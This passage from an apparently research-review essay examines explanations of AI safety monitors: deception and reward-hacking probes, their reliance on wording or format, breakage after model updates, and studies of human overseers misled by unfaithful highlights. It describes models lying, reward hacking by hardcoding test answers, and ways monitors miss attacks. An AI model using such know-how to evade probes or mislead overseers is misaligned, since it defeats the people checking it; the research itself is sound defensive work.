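The optimizer that produced the mask matched only the probe's score and had no access to the model's answers, yet the mask's features flipped almost three times as many answers as the top features by weight. This result supports the use of masks, because the features that better explained the probe also better explained the model's behaviour. The weaker result comes from ranking features by weight alone. The exact shares of a linear probe's logit, described earlier, avoid this fault because they multiply each weight by an activation.

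The mask could succeed only because the model uses this probe's direction, or something close to it. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the whole direction, 18.1% of the answers flipped. If the model ignored a probe's direction, even a perfect mask would select features that explain the probe's score well but have little or no effect on the model's behaviour.

The shared features are harder to interpret. Removing them flipped 12.1% of the answers but changed the probe's score by only 4.9%, so most of their effect on the answers probably came through parts of the activation that the probe doesn't use. An overseer can learn something from the shared features about why the model answered as it did, but very little about why the probe gave its score.

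Removing these features also did not make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, the model changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False" regardless of the correct answer, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. An engineer who tries to repair a deceptive model by deleting the features behind a flag could make it worse.

### How far this result carries

The experiment covers one main probe on one layer of one model, with one autoencoder and one-word answers. The model also lied because it was instructed to. A monitor for deception in long agent transcripts would have to handle much more varied cases.

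Tiwari and colleagues left out a second truth probe, a logistic regression, because its 30 most important features changed greatly with the penalty on large weights used in training. Only about four of them were the same under the strongest penalty as under no penalty, even though training accuracy was always at least 98%. Two developers could therefore build almost equally accurate monitors and get almost entirely different reasons from them.

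They also tried the method on a probe for reward hacking, which detects code that passes the visible tests by hardcoding the answers. This was the closest they came to testing a working safety monitor, and the method failed. The autoencoder's features accounted for only 26% of the probe's score, and the other 74% came from the part of the activations that the autoencoder could not reproduce. Removing the mask's top 50 features changed 32.7% of the probe's decisions on the reconstructed activations, but only 2.1% on the real ones. The mask therefore explained the probe's behaviour on reconstructed activations, whereas a deployed probe would read the real ones. A developer can easily detect this problem by running the probe on the reconstructed activations and checking whether the score stays nearly the same.

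### Testing whether the model uses a direction

Removing a probe's whole direction is a necessity check. If u is that direction scaled to length 1, the check replaces each activation vector h with

h − (u·h)u

and lets the model continue. If the behaviour changes more than it does after the removal of random directions, the model was probably using something along u.

Many researchers instead test a probe by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction u to the activations. This shows whether the addition can change the model's behaviour. A large enough multiple may do so even if the behaviour doesn't normally depend on that direction, so successful steering can't replace the necessity check.

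*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows why the comparison with random directions matters. The researchers trained a probe to detect whether a model's written analysis of some code identifies a security flaw. Removing the probe's direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing a random direction changed between 5 and 11, so the evidence that this particular direction matters is only borderline (p = 0.051).

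A negative result is ambiguous too. Later layers may rebuild the missing information, or the model may hold it in several directions. The developer may also have tested the wrong layer. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, looked for the best layers for detecting and for steering three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. For deception, the best layers for the two tasks were nearly the same. But high-stakes situations were easiest to detect at layer 20 and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) at layer 19, while steering worked best at layers 6 to 10 for both. The model may already have used the information by the layer where a probe works best.

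Bajwa and Poesio also found that a direction can affect what a model reports about a conversation with little effect on what the model does. When they pushed the activations strongly towards "high-stakes" on real conversations, the model's judgment of whether a conversation was high-stakes moved by more than the normal gap between low-stakes and high-stakes ones. The ratings of its own replies rose only from 1.7 to 2.4 on a ten-point scale. Another language model gave these ratings, and nobody compared them with human ratings. Still, a developer who reports that a direction is "causal" should state which output it changed.

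### Probes that respond to wording or format

A validity audit tests whether the probe detects the intended property. The simplest step is to train a classifier on the text alone and compare its performance with the probe's. Li and colleagues did this for their security probes, which detected steps in the model's reasoning with ROC AUCs between 0.84 and 0.98. The text classifiers did about as well, so the probes may have detected little more than the wording of the text.

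*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines a probe that seemed to identify which of three kinds of reasoning a model was using. Its accuracy was 100%, but the examples of each kind of reasoning came from a different set of questions. When the researchers removed information about the source, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, roughly what guessing would give.

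That fall is weaker evidence than it appears. Each kind of reasoning had only one source, so removing the source also removes the label, and almost any probe would then fall to chance. The experiment shows that these data can't distinguish a reasoning probe from a format probe, but the activations may still contain information about reasoning. Developers of safety monitors often have the same problem. If their attacks come from one collection and their harmless prompts from another, they need some examples of both from the same source.

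Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found a similar problem in probes for evaluation awareness, which are meant to detect whether a model registers that someone is testing it. Researchers build such a probe by subtracting the average activations on ordinary prompts from the average on prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and paired them to make 36 probes, all using the same tasks. In one family of four models, the correlation between a model's size and its score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending only on the wording, so a researcher could have concluded either that larger models are more aware of tests or that they are less aware.

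A classifier that only counted words could also separate the standard test data, with a ROC AUC of 0.993, because the "test" items were multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests. Each original probe is an average of differences between paired prompts. Noël then built control probes by randomly reversing the sign of each difference, which destroys the probe's meaning but keeps everything else. These controls reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. The published scores are therefore poor evidence that models detect when they are being tested, though models may still do so.

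Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested deception probes more directly. They wrote cases that contain false statements but no attempt to mislead anyone, such as an actor reciting a line about a grandmother's surgery, and ran two published probes for Llama-3.3-70B on them. Both probes raised false alarms on 87% to 100% of the sarcastic remarks, recited lines and games in which the player must give a wrong answer. When the model translated or paraphrased a deceptive line, the rate was below 36%. The translations repeat the same falsehoods, so the probes probably respond to how a falsehood is presented as well as to the falsehood itself.

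The two probes also gave conflicting results. When the model answered as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, one probe flagged 96% of the answers and the other flagged 4%. The probes differed only in the deception examples their developers trained them on. Gupta and colleagues caution that other probes might do better.

### A thermometer need not cause the fever

Defenders of probes can reasonably reply to the demand for causal evidence that a probe could detect deception through a side effect that plays no part in producing the lie. Doctors can rely on a thermometer because a fever reliably raises the reading, even though cooling the thermometer doesn't cure the fever. Gupta and colleagues accept this point, writing that failed steering weakens claims about the mechanism but does not refute a feature's usefulness for detection.

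Deception must cause a good probe's reading, just as fever causes a thermometer's. A calendar can also predict fevers, because more people have flu in winter, but it would make the same prediction for a healthy patient in January as for a sick one. Similarly, a probe that responds to role-play wording works as long as role-play and deception occur together.

The table sets out how different tests would come out for three imaginary deception probes, all highly accurate on ordinary test data.

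| The probe responds to | Remove its direction | Keep the wording, change whether the model deceives |
|---|---|---|
| a cause of the deception | behaviour changes | score changes |
| a side effect of the deception | behaviour stays the same | score changes |
| role-play wording | behaviour may change | score stays the same |

The necessity check can reject a useful probe that responds to a side effect. It can also accept a bad probe that responds to role-play wording, since a model may well use that wording to decide how to answer. For detection, the more informative test keeps the wording fixed and varies the property, or does the reverse, as Gupta and colleagues did with their actors.

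Li and colleagues call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the model's computation, and call a behaviour monitorable if a monitor detects it better than a simple baseline does. They provide evidence that either can occur without the other, although their monitors were language models that read text. In the security study, they had some causal evidence that the model used its written reasoning. A panel of three language models still judged the analyses badly, even when given the correct answers. For the main model, the panel was right 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have been right 53% of the time.

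In their other study, they added a false claim that an expert favoured a wrong answer, and the model often switched to that answer. A monitor identified the switches in all 22 test cases. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism inside the model failed, but the monitor worked without one. A rule that only compared the final answer with the correct one did just as well. This limits the result, because the rule requires the correct answer, which an overseer of a deployed model usually doesn't have.

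A perfect explanation of a probe can help an overseer even if it doesn't show what caused the model's behaviour. For example, if the highlights for a deception flag fall on "Your line is", the overseer can see that the probe is responding to a rehearsal.

A probe that detects only a side effect of deception is enough when the overseer just has to decide which cases to look at, and when developers have tested the probe on cases like those it is now used on. It is not enough for someone who wants to change the model, because removing the side effect leaves the deception in place and stops the probe from detecting it. The probe may also fail in unfamiliar settings. Bajwa and Poesio's best deception probes had a perfect ROC AUC of 1.0 on data like their training data, but no probe scored above 0.71 on role-played conversations.

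### When the model is updated

Developers update models often, and an update can move the information about a behaviour to a different direction in the activations without changing the behaviour or losing the information.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small language models, updated the models, and tested the same probes again. The probes' ROC AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, but in only 1% to 3% of cases after quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast for fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse requests.

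New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so most of the information had survived. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels, by learning a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This repair succeeded in all 111 cases that needed it, where success meant recovering at least half of the lost performance or raising the ROC AUC above 0.70.

A probe may last longer if it responds to a feature the model uses, because fine-tuning can't freely move that feature without changing the model's output. Duan's results are consistent with this idea but don't establish it. Probes for refusal had large drops in only 8% of cases, compared with 57% for probes that detect personal information. Gupta and colleagues also cite experiments in which removing a single direction stopped several models from refusing. But the refusal probes were also the most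 accurate to begin with, which may have protected them. Nobody seems to have tested whether probes that pass a necessity check survive updates better than equally accurate probes that fail it.

Updating a model can also make a probe's threshold unreliable, even when the probe still ranks cases correctly. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version. Across 18 tests, the ROC AUC, which measures only ranking, never changed by more than 0.006. Yet when they replaced the original Mistral-7B with the version trained to follow instructions, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1% to 15% on one dataset. Between two later versions of Mistral, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%.

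Highlights can also miss them. Suppose a probe flags requests with a logit above 0. Harmless requests average −3, and the Equifax request has a logit of −0.5, so the monitor lets it through. An update then shifts every request's activations by the same amount, which adds 1 to every logit. The Equifax request now scores 0.5 and goes to an overseer.

If the explanation compares the request with the new average of −2, the difference is 2.5, as it was before the update, and every activation has the same share of it. The highlights would then be identical for a request that passes and a request that is flagged. If the explanation uses the old average of −3, the difference is 3.5, and the extra 1 comes from the same activations in every request. A developer who finds the same extra amount in every request should reset the threshold before asking an overseer to study the highlights. In nine of their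 tests, Shire and Kim reset the threshold using only stored harmless prompts, and the false alarm rate returned to about 1% each time.

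## What people do with explanations when they review flags

Fidelity scores and retraining tests evaluate explanations by running models, not by observing the overseers who use them. Researchers also disagree about whether explanations improve overseers' decisions. An excellent fidelity score does no good if overseers misread the explanation, and even a low-scoring explanation might still prompt them to look at a case more carefully.

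Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people review a safety monitor's flags with and without a mask. The evidence comes from related tasks, such as sorting phishing emails, checking facts, inspecting products and judging image classifiers.

### Predicting what the model will do

Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that better decisions alone don't show that an explanation is faithful. A stricter test is whether the explanation lets someone predict how the model will behave on related inputs. For the Equifax request, an overseer would study the highlights and then guess whether the probe would flag the same question about an unnamed company. If the highlights fall on "exploited" and "vulnerability" but the probe responds to company names, the overseer will probably guess wrong.

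Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this test to language models' explanations of their own answers. These explanations are written text, not masks, and the predictors were language models, not people. Eighteen models answered two-choice questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient with a certain profile has heart disease, and explained each answer. Five language models then predicted the answer to a second question that differed in at most two details, once without the explanation and once with it. There were 7,000 such pairs of questions. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

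gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is the 9-point improvement divided by the original 30% error rate, or 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Mayne and colleagues consider this good evidence that the explanations contain real information about how the models decide.

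But most of this benefit remained when the researchers swapped each explanation for one by a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. The other model may have decided in a similar way, so its explanation could happen to be partly right. Still, it had no access to the first model's reasons, so a good score on this test is weak evidence of faithfulness.

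The average also doesn't show that 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, explaining that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Experiments with people have tested explanations that highlight parts of an image. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) evaluated these highlights with 1,150 participants and found that the usefulness of each highlighting method varied widely across three scenarios. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people studied a classifier's decisions and then predicted new ones. Their predictions were worse with uninformative explanations than with no explanations.

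### Better judgment or greater willingness

An overseer can make two kinds of mistake, dismissing a flag on a real attack or confirming a flag on a harmless request. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, uses both error rates to separate skill from willingness. Let H be the share of real attacks that the overseer confirms, and F the share of harmless flagged requests that the overseer wrongly confirms. Then

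d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2,

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the overseer tells attacks from harmless requests. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the overseer demands before confirming a flag, so a lower c means a greater willingness to confirm.

The table shows an invented example with two kinds of highlights.

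| Overseer sees | H (%) | F (%) | d′ | c | Accuracy if 50% of flags are real (%) | Accuracy if 80% are real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| score only | 80 | 40 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| persuasive highlights | 90 | 57 | 1.1 | −0.7 | 66.5 | 80.6 |
| informative highlights | 90 | 25 | 2.0 | −0.3 | 82.5 | 87.0 |

The persuasive highlights make the overseer confirm more flags, both real and false. If most flags are real, the overseer's accuracy rises, even though they are no better at telling real flags from false ones. Readers of a study that reports only accuracy could mistake this for an improvement in judgment.

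*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found an almost pure shift in criterion, though its overseers were five language models. The models had to approve or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. Each recommendation came with an account of how it had been checked, and the researchers varied how thorough the claimed check was. The overseers caught at least 99% of errors at every level of detail. But with more detail, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Two Claude models barely changed. In a cascade where a language model reviews a probe's uncertain cases, adding an explanation of the probe's score could therefore change how many prompts the language model blocks.

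*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person working with an alerting system should need less evidence to accept a threat after an alert than after no alert. But a mask search produces highlights for every flag, right or wrong, so their presence gives an overseer no reason to be more willing to confirm a flag.

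### Security analysts

Security analysts who sort alerts do work much like reviewing a monitor's flags. The largest experiment is Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, a Microsoft study of the company's own AI agent for sorting emails that employees have reported as suspicious. It involved 167 professional analysts, who each classified 25 emails. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts with short written rationales, and a control group of 52 worked without AI. (The remaining 59 got the emails in the agent's order of priority but did not see its verdicts.)

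The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict and attaching a rationale that fitted the email. Each analyst's queue contained one harmless email that the agent appeared to flag and one malicious email that it appeared to clear. The table shows how often analysts called each kind of email malicious.

| Email | With verdict and rationale (%) | Without AI (%) |
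|---|---|---|
| malicious, flagged | 88 | 82 |
| harmless, wrongly flagged | 54 | 48 |
| harmless, cleared | 14 | 35 |
| malicious, wrongly cleared | 54 | 83 |

For the cleared emails, these averages give a d′ of 1.3 without the agent and 1.2 with it, while c rises from −0.3 to 0.5. Analysts who had the agent were much less willing to call an email malicious, but no better at telling which ones were. They missed 46% of the wrongly cleared attacks, compared with 17% in the control group. Relying on the agent was reasonable, because it was right about 95% of the emails it cleared, and the analysts knew this. They made about three mistakes per 20 cleared emails, compared with seven in the control group. Whether making fewer mistakes overall justifies missing more attacks depends on how much harm a missed attack does.

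A monitor's overseer normally sees only flags, so the first two rows are more relevant. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Bono concludes that analysts did not automatically accept the agent's verdicts that emails were malicious. But each analyst saw only one wrong flag, and by a rough calculation the data are compatible with analysts confirming wrong flags up to 25 percentage points more often. Analysts without AI accepted about half of the wrongly flagged emails, so a good explanation could have helped a lot, but these rationales didn't. The experiment can't separate the effects of the rationale and the verdict, because analysts with AI always saw both.

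Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. One style was a counterfactual, which states what would have changed the AI's verdict, such as the sender's address not being on a list of known threats. Accuracy was 65% with a display of the AI's confidence, 71% with a short written rationale, 78% with a counterfactual, and 82% with a confidence display plus an optional rationale. The last two did not differ significantly in accuracy, and counterfactuals took the most time and effort.

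These numbers rank the explanation styles but don't show that any of them is better than no explanation, because every participant always had an explanation. Rajhans also doesn't report missed threats and wrongly confirmed alerts separately, so some of the improvement could be a change in how readily participants confirmed alerts. Novices sometimes over-relied on written rationales, accepting them uncritically. The good result for counterfactuals is encouraging for masks, because an overseer can turn a mask into a counterfactual by removing the highlighted words and running the monitor again.

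Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) found in *Explainability and Hate Speech* that professional social media moderators often ignored generic explanations. These explanations had no effect on the moderators' speed, while structured ones made them 7.4% faster.

### When highlights point to the wrong place

The clearest evidence that a bad highlight can be worse than none comes from simulated quality control in a chocolate factory. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports two experiments with 30 people each. Participants had up to five seconds to decide whether a tray of 81 chocolate bars contained a faulty one. In the AI-assisted trials they always knew the AI's verdict, and in half of these trials they also saw a red box around the supposed fault whenever the AI reported one. The second experiment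 used only hard-to-see faults. The table shows the percentage of wrong decisions when the AI had reported a fault.

| Tray | Experiment 1: no box | Experiment 1: box | Experiment 2: no box | Experiment 2: box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fault inside the box | 19.3 | 5.0 | 32.7 | 1.9 |
| fault outside the box | 17.2 | 27.4 | 29.3 | 54.1 |
| no fault | 7.9 | 8.1 | 9.5 | 6.7 |

In the second row, the AI's verdict was correct and only the box was wrong. Eye tracking in the second experiment showed that a misplaced box cut the time people spent searching the rest of the tray from 2.6 to 1.6 seconds. They looked at the real fault in 54% of trials, compared with 75% without a box. People apparently checked the box, found an intact bar and often concluded that the AI had made a mistake.

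An overseer could wrongly dismiss a flag in the same way. Suppose an agent's transcript contains a planted instruction on page 40, and an unfaithful mask highlights a harmless passage on page 3. The overseer reads page 3, sees nothing wrong and closes the case. With only a score, the overseer would have had to search the whole transcript. The mask is worse than none here because the evidence is all in one place and the overseer, who has little time, relies on the mask to decide where to look.

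A plausible but unfaithful mask can also lead an overseer to confirm a false flag. Highlights on "exploited" and "vulnerability" seem to justify the flag on the Equifax request, so a hurried overseer might accept it. Without highlights, the same person might have read the whole sentence and recognised a history question. Müller and colleagues did not find this effect when they put boxes on faultless trays, as the error rate did not change significantly. But anyone could see that the bar inside the box was intact, whereas a harmless request can contain words that look suspicious.

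The experiment tests misplaced highlights, which are not quite the same as unfaithful ones. Müller and colleagues positioned the boxes by hand and counted a box as misplaced if it was away from the fault, regardless of what the AI had used. A faithful highlight can therefore be misplaced. If a monitor correctly flags an attack because of a company name, a faithful mask highlights the name, and an overseer who expects highlights to mark the harmful part may dismiss the flag. Overseers need to know that highlights show what the monitor responded to, which may not be where the harm is.

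Across all trials in the second experiment, the boxes still cut errors from 24.3% to 12.5%, because most were in the right place. At the error rates in the table, boxes on faulty trays would do more harm than good only if over half of them were misplaced. A developer could estimate a monitor's break-even point by showing overseers good and bad highlights on flags with known answers.

### Noticing that a model relies on a false cue

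Engineers use explanations for a different purpose, to find out whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, such as company names. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this use with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for use. Some of the classifiers relied on a false cue that the researchers had planted in the training photographs. The researchers warned one group about possible false cues but not the other.

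The table shows the median ratings. SmoothGrad highlights pixels. TCAV measures how much a concept the user chooses, such as stripes, affects the classifier's output. The last method shows the training examples that most influenced a decision.

| Explanation | No warning: sound classifier | No warning: faulty classifier | Warning: sound classifier | Warning: faulty classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
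| none | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation method helped people who had not been warned, and that only TCAV led people who had been warned to reject the faulty classifier. Their first conclusion seems slightly too harsh. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the faulty classifier a lower median rating than the sound one, while people without explanations rated both the same. A rating of 3 is not a rejection, but that much doubt might lead an engineer to run further tests.

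The highlights could also mark a feature that the classifier did not rely on. In a test without participants, the researchers added a hospital tag to photographs and compared each map of highlights with an ideal map that marked only the tag. On the dog photographs, gradient maps had a similarity of 0.71 to the ideal map when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not, so an engineer would have seen the tag highlighted either way. For the same reason, a highlight on "Equifax" is only a reason to suspect that a probe responds to company names, and the engineer should still change the name and rerun the probe to check.

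Later work gives mixed results. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown false cues after all. Its evidence is a computed score, however, and people may overlook differences that a program can measure. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested online participants with three levels of persuasive padding in explanations of a biased model. According to its title, the padding led to unjustified support for the model.

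### Evidence that the overseer can check

Google DeepMind studies "amplified oversight", the use of AI to help people supervise AI systems whose work is hard to judge. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid online raters whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker handled the sentences it was confident about and left the rest to people, much like the cascade that Kramár and colleagues describe. On the 280 sentences left to people, the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of its output.

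Raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. The only help that significantly improved accuracy, to 73.3%, was showing raters the fact-checker's search results and quotations from web pages without its reasoning or verdict. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, but did not change significantly where it was wrong (61.5% to 64.0%).

Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to 86% where the verdict was right, but lowered it significantly below that of unaided raters where the verdict was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing raters two opposing arguments didn't cause over-reliance, but it didn't help either.

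The benefits also depended on experience. By a later round, the raters' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped with the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence now lowered accuracy. Overseers who review flags every day would also gain experience, so developers should repeat any test of explanations after some months of use.

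Quotations helped because raters could use them to check the sentence itself. Highlights on a prompt are less useful for this because they describe the monitor and add no information about whether the user is planning an attack. Earlier research fits this reading. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept an AI's advice more often, whether or not it was correct. Follow-up work linked this effect to displays of feature importance and found that showing similar examples improved decisions. A monitor's developers could try showing the overseer earlier requests with similar activations and what reviewers found in each case.

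*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) found that people followed wrong AI advice less often when the explanation made the mistake easier to spot. The comparison was exploratory, and only 31 of the 286 participants saw the two new kinds of explanation. The result suggests that faithful masks could help reviewers spot a monitor's mistakes. For example, the highlight on "Equifax" would expose a probe's reliance on company names.

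Overseers may not be able to tell which kind of explanation they have. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people supervising AI agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but often didn't produce the evidence needed to expose a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they caught varied widely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Developers therefore can't judge whether highlights help from overseers' confidence. They need to mix cases with known answers into the review queue and count both kinds of mistake.

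## How faithful an explanation must be for each oversight decision

How many overseer mistakes developers can accept depends on what the overseer does after reading the explanation, so developers can't set a limit just by counting mistakes. A misleading highlight may delay review by a few days if it only moves a flag to the end of the queue. If the overseer closes the case because of it, nobody will look at that attack again. Sun suggests that no single form of explanation or measure of its quality is enough for every application, and a single required level of faithfulness wouldn't be enough either.

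### Faithful to which changes, and how closely

Madsen and colleagues, who built Steerling-8B, define faithfulness in a way that allows for such differences. An explanation is faithful relative to a model, a set of interventions (changes someone might make to the input or the activations) and a tolerance ξ. It must meet two conditions. The first, agreement, requires that the explanation predict the effect of each intervention closely enough:

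|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ.

Here Δℓ is the actual change in the model's logit, and Δ̂ℓ is the change the explanation implies before anyone runs the model again. The second condition, validity, requires that developers trained the model on inputs like those the interventions produce.

The set of interventions matters, as the earlier monitor that flags any request containing "breach" or "exploited" shows. Its logit is 2 when the request contains either word or both, and −2 when it contains neither. Suppose one explanation credits "breach" with the whole difference of 4, as a one-word mask suggests, and another credits each word with its Shapley value of 2.

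| Intervention | Actual fall in logit | Fall predicted by the one-word mask | Fall predicted by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| remove "breach" | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| remove "exploited" | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| remove both | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both explanations give the exact effect of removing both words. If only "breach" is removed, the mask is off by 4 and the Shapley values are off by 2.

How much error is acceptable in an explanation depends on how close the predicted score is to the threshold. In the earlier probe with two activations, replacing h₁ with its average gave a logit of 1.8, and replacing h₂ with its average gave 1.0. The threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a logit of 1.39, so only replacing h₂ removes the flag. An explanation that predicts both logits to within 0.38 will still identify the correct replacement, but one that is off by 0.5 may not.

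Validity is easier to dispute, because it matters more for questions about what a monitor has learned than for questions about how it behaves under attack. Madsen and colleagues argue that methods such as SHAP often fail this condition because they replace words with values the model never encountered in training. But to find out whether attackers could evade the monitor with strange characters, an overseer needs to try strange characters, even if the training data contained none. The condition also favors Madsen and colleagues, whose company trained its own model on masked tokens.

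They also ask how much of a prediction an explanation covers. In the earlier XG-Guard example, the token values accounted for 0.5 of an agent's score of 2.5, or 20%. Even correct numbers can mislead if a concept's label is incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labeled "sports" that also encodes gender.

The table applies these ideas to five decisions.

| Decision | What the explanation must get right | Average or single cases | Test |
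|---|---|---|---|
| Order the review queue | a rough ranking | average | check how early known attacks come up |
| Dismiss a flag | necessity | single cases, especially real attacks | rerun the monitor without the highlighted part |
| Repair the monitor | prediction on related inputs, stability | average over one kind of input | change the suspected cue in many prompts |
| Act against a user or system | sufficiency, necessity and stability | single cases | rerun the monitor on this case, and find separate evidence of harm |
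| Certify the monitor | all four properties | share of bad cases, for each kind of input | plant known cues and search for failures, with access to the monitor |

### Ordering the queue and dismissing flags

Suppose a monitor raises 1,000 flags, of which 50 are real attacks. The overseer dismisses a flag whenever its mask highlights a harmless cue. Assume that a faithful mask on a real attack always highlights something suspicious, while an unfaithful one highlights a harmless cue half the time. If a share f of the masks on real attacks are faithful, the overseer wrongly dismisses

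50 · (1 − f) · 0.5

real attacks.

| Faithful masks, all flags (%) | Faithful masks, real attacks (%) | Real attacks dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 60 | 10 |
| 90 | 50 | 12.5 |

The last row is worse than the second, even though its average is much better. This case is realistic because real attacks are unusual inputs, and masks may be less reliable on them. Real attacks make up only 5% of the flags, so they barely affect the average. Masks that are faithful for 95% of harmless flags and for none of the real attacks would still average about 90%, but the overseer would dismiss 25 of the 50 attacks.

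Developers therefore need to measure faithfulness on real attacks separately, which takes a lot of reviewing. If the masks on 29 randomly chosen attacks are all faithful, a developer can be 95% confident that at least 90% of masks on real attacks are faithful, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If one in every 20 flags is a real attack, finding 29 takes about 580 full reviews. Showing that at least 99% are faithful the same way takes 299 attacks, or about 6,000 reviews. Simulated attacks take less reviewing, but the masks may behave differently on them.

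The overseer could instead use the same masks only to order the queue, leaving flags with harmless cues until last. They will still see every flagged attack if they read the whole queue. If they read 200 flags a day, the last ones wait until the fifth day, which may be acceptable for a suspicious account but not for an agent that is deleting files. If new flags always arrive faster than the overseer can read them, the overseer never reaches the flags at the end, which has the same effect as dismissing them.

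Ordering a queue doesn't strictly require faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, would order one very well.

Faithfulness also doesn't guarantee safe dismissals. The calculation assumed that faithful masks on real attacks always highlight something suspicious, but a monitor may recognise some attacks by a company name. If it does so for a share q of them, the number of attacks dismissed becomes

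50 · (f · q + (1 − f) · 0.5).

With f at 90% and q at 10%, the overseer dismisses 7 attacks. With perfectly faithful masks, the overseer would still dismiss 5. If q were above 50%, more faithful masks would increase the losses.

An overseer can make dismissals safer by rerunning the monitor without the highlighted cue and reading further if the request is still flagged. This check would catch many of the unfaithful masks in the example, because removing a word that the monitor didn't rely on usually leaves the score high. It takes one run per flag and tests the individual case, which an average can't do. But if the monitor flagged a real attack only because of a company name, removing the name would clear the flag, so the overseer still has to read the request before closing the case.

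### Repairing the monitor

An engineer who sees a highlight on "Equifax" wants to know how the probe will treat other prompts with company names. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular explanation methods can be no better than guessing at such questions.

Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its importance values add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the value it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

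Three simple monitors illustrate the problem. Each computes its logit from one activation, h, by interpolating linearly between the values in the table. The baseline is h = 0, and the flagged request has h = 1.

| Monitor | Logit at h = 0 | h = 0.5 | h = 1 | h = 1.5 | Effect of raising h slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | logit rises |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | logit falls |
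| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no change |

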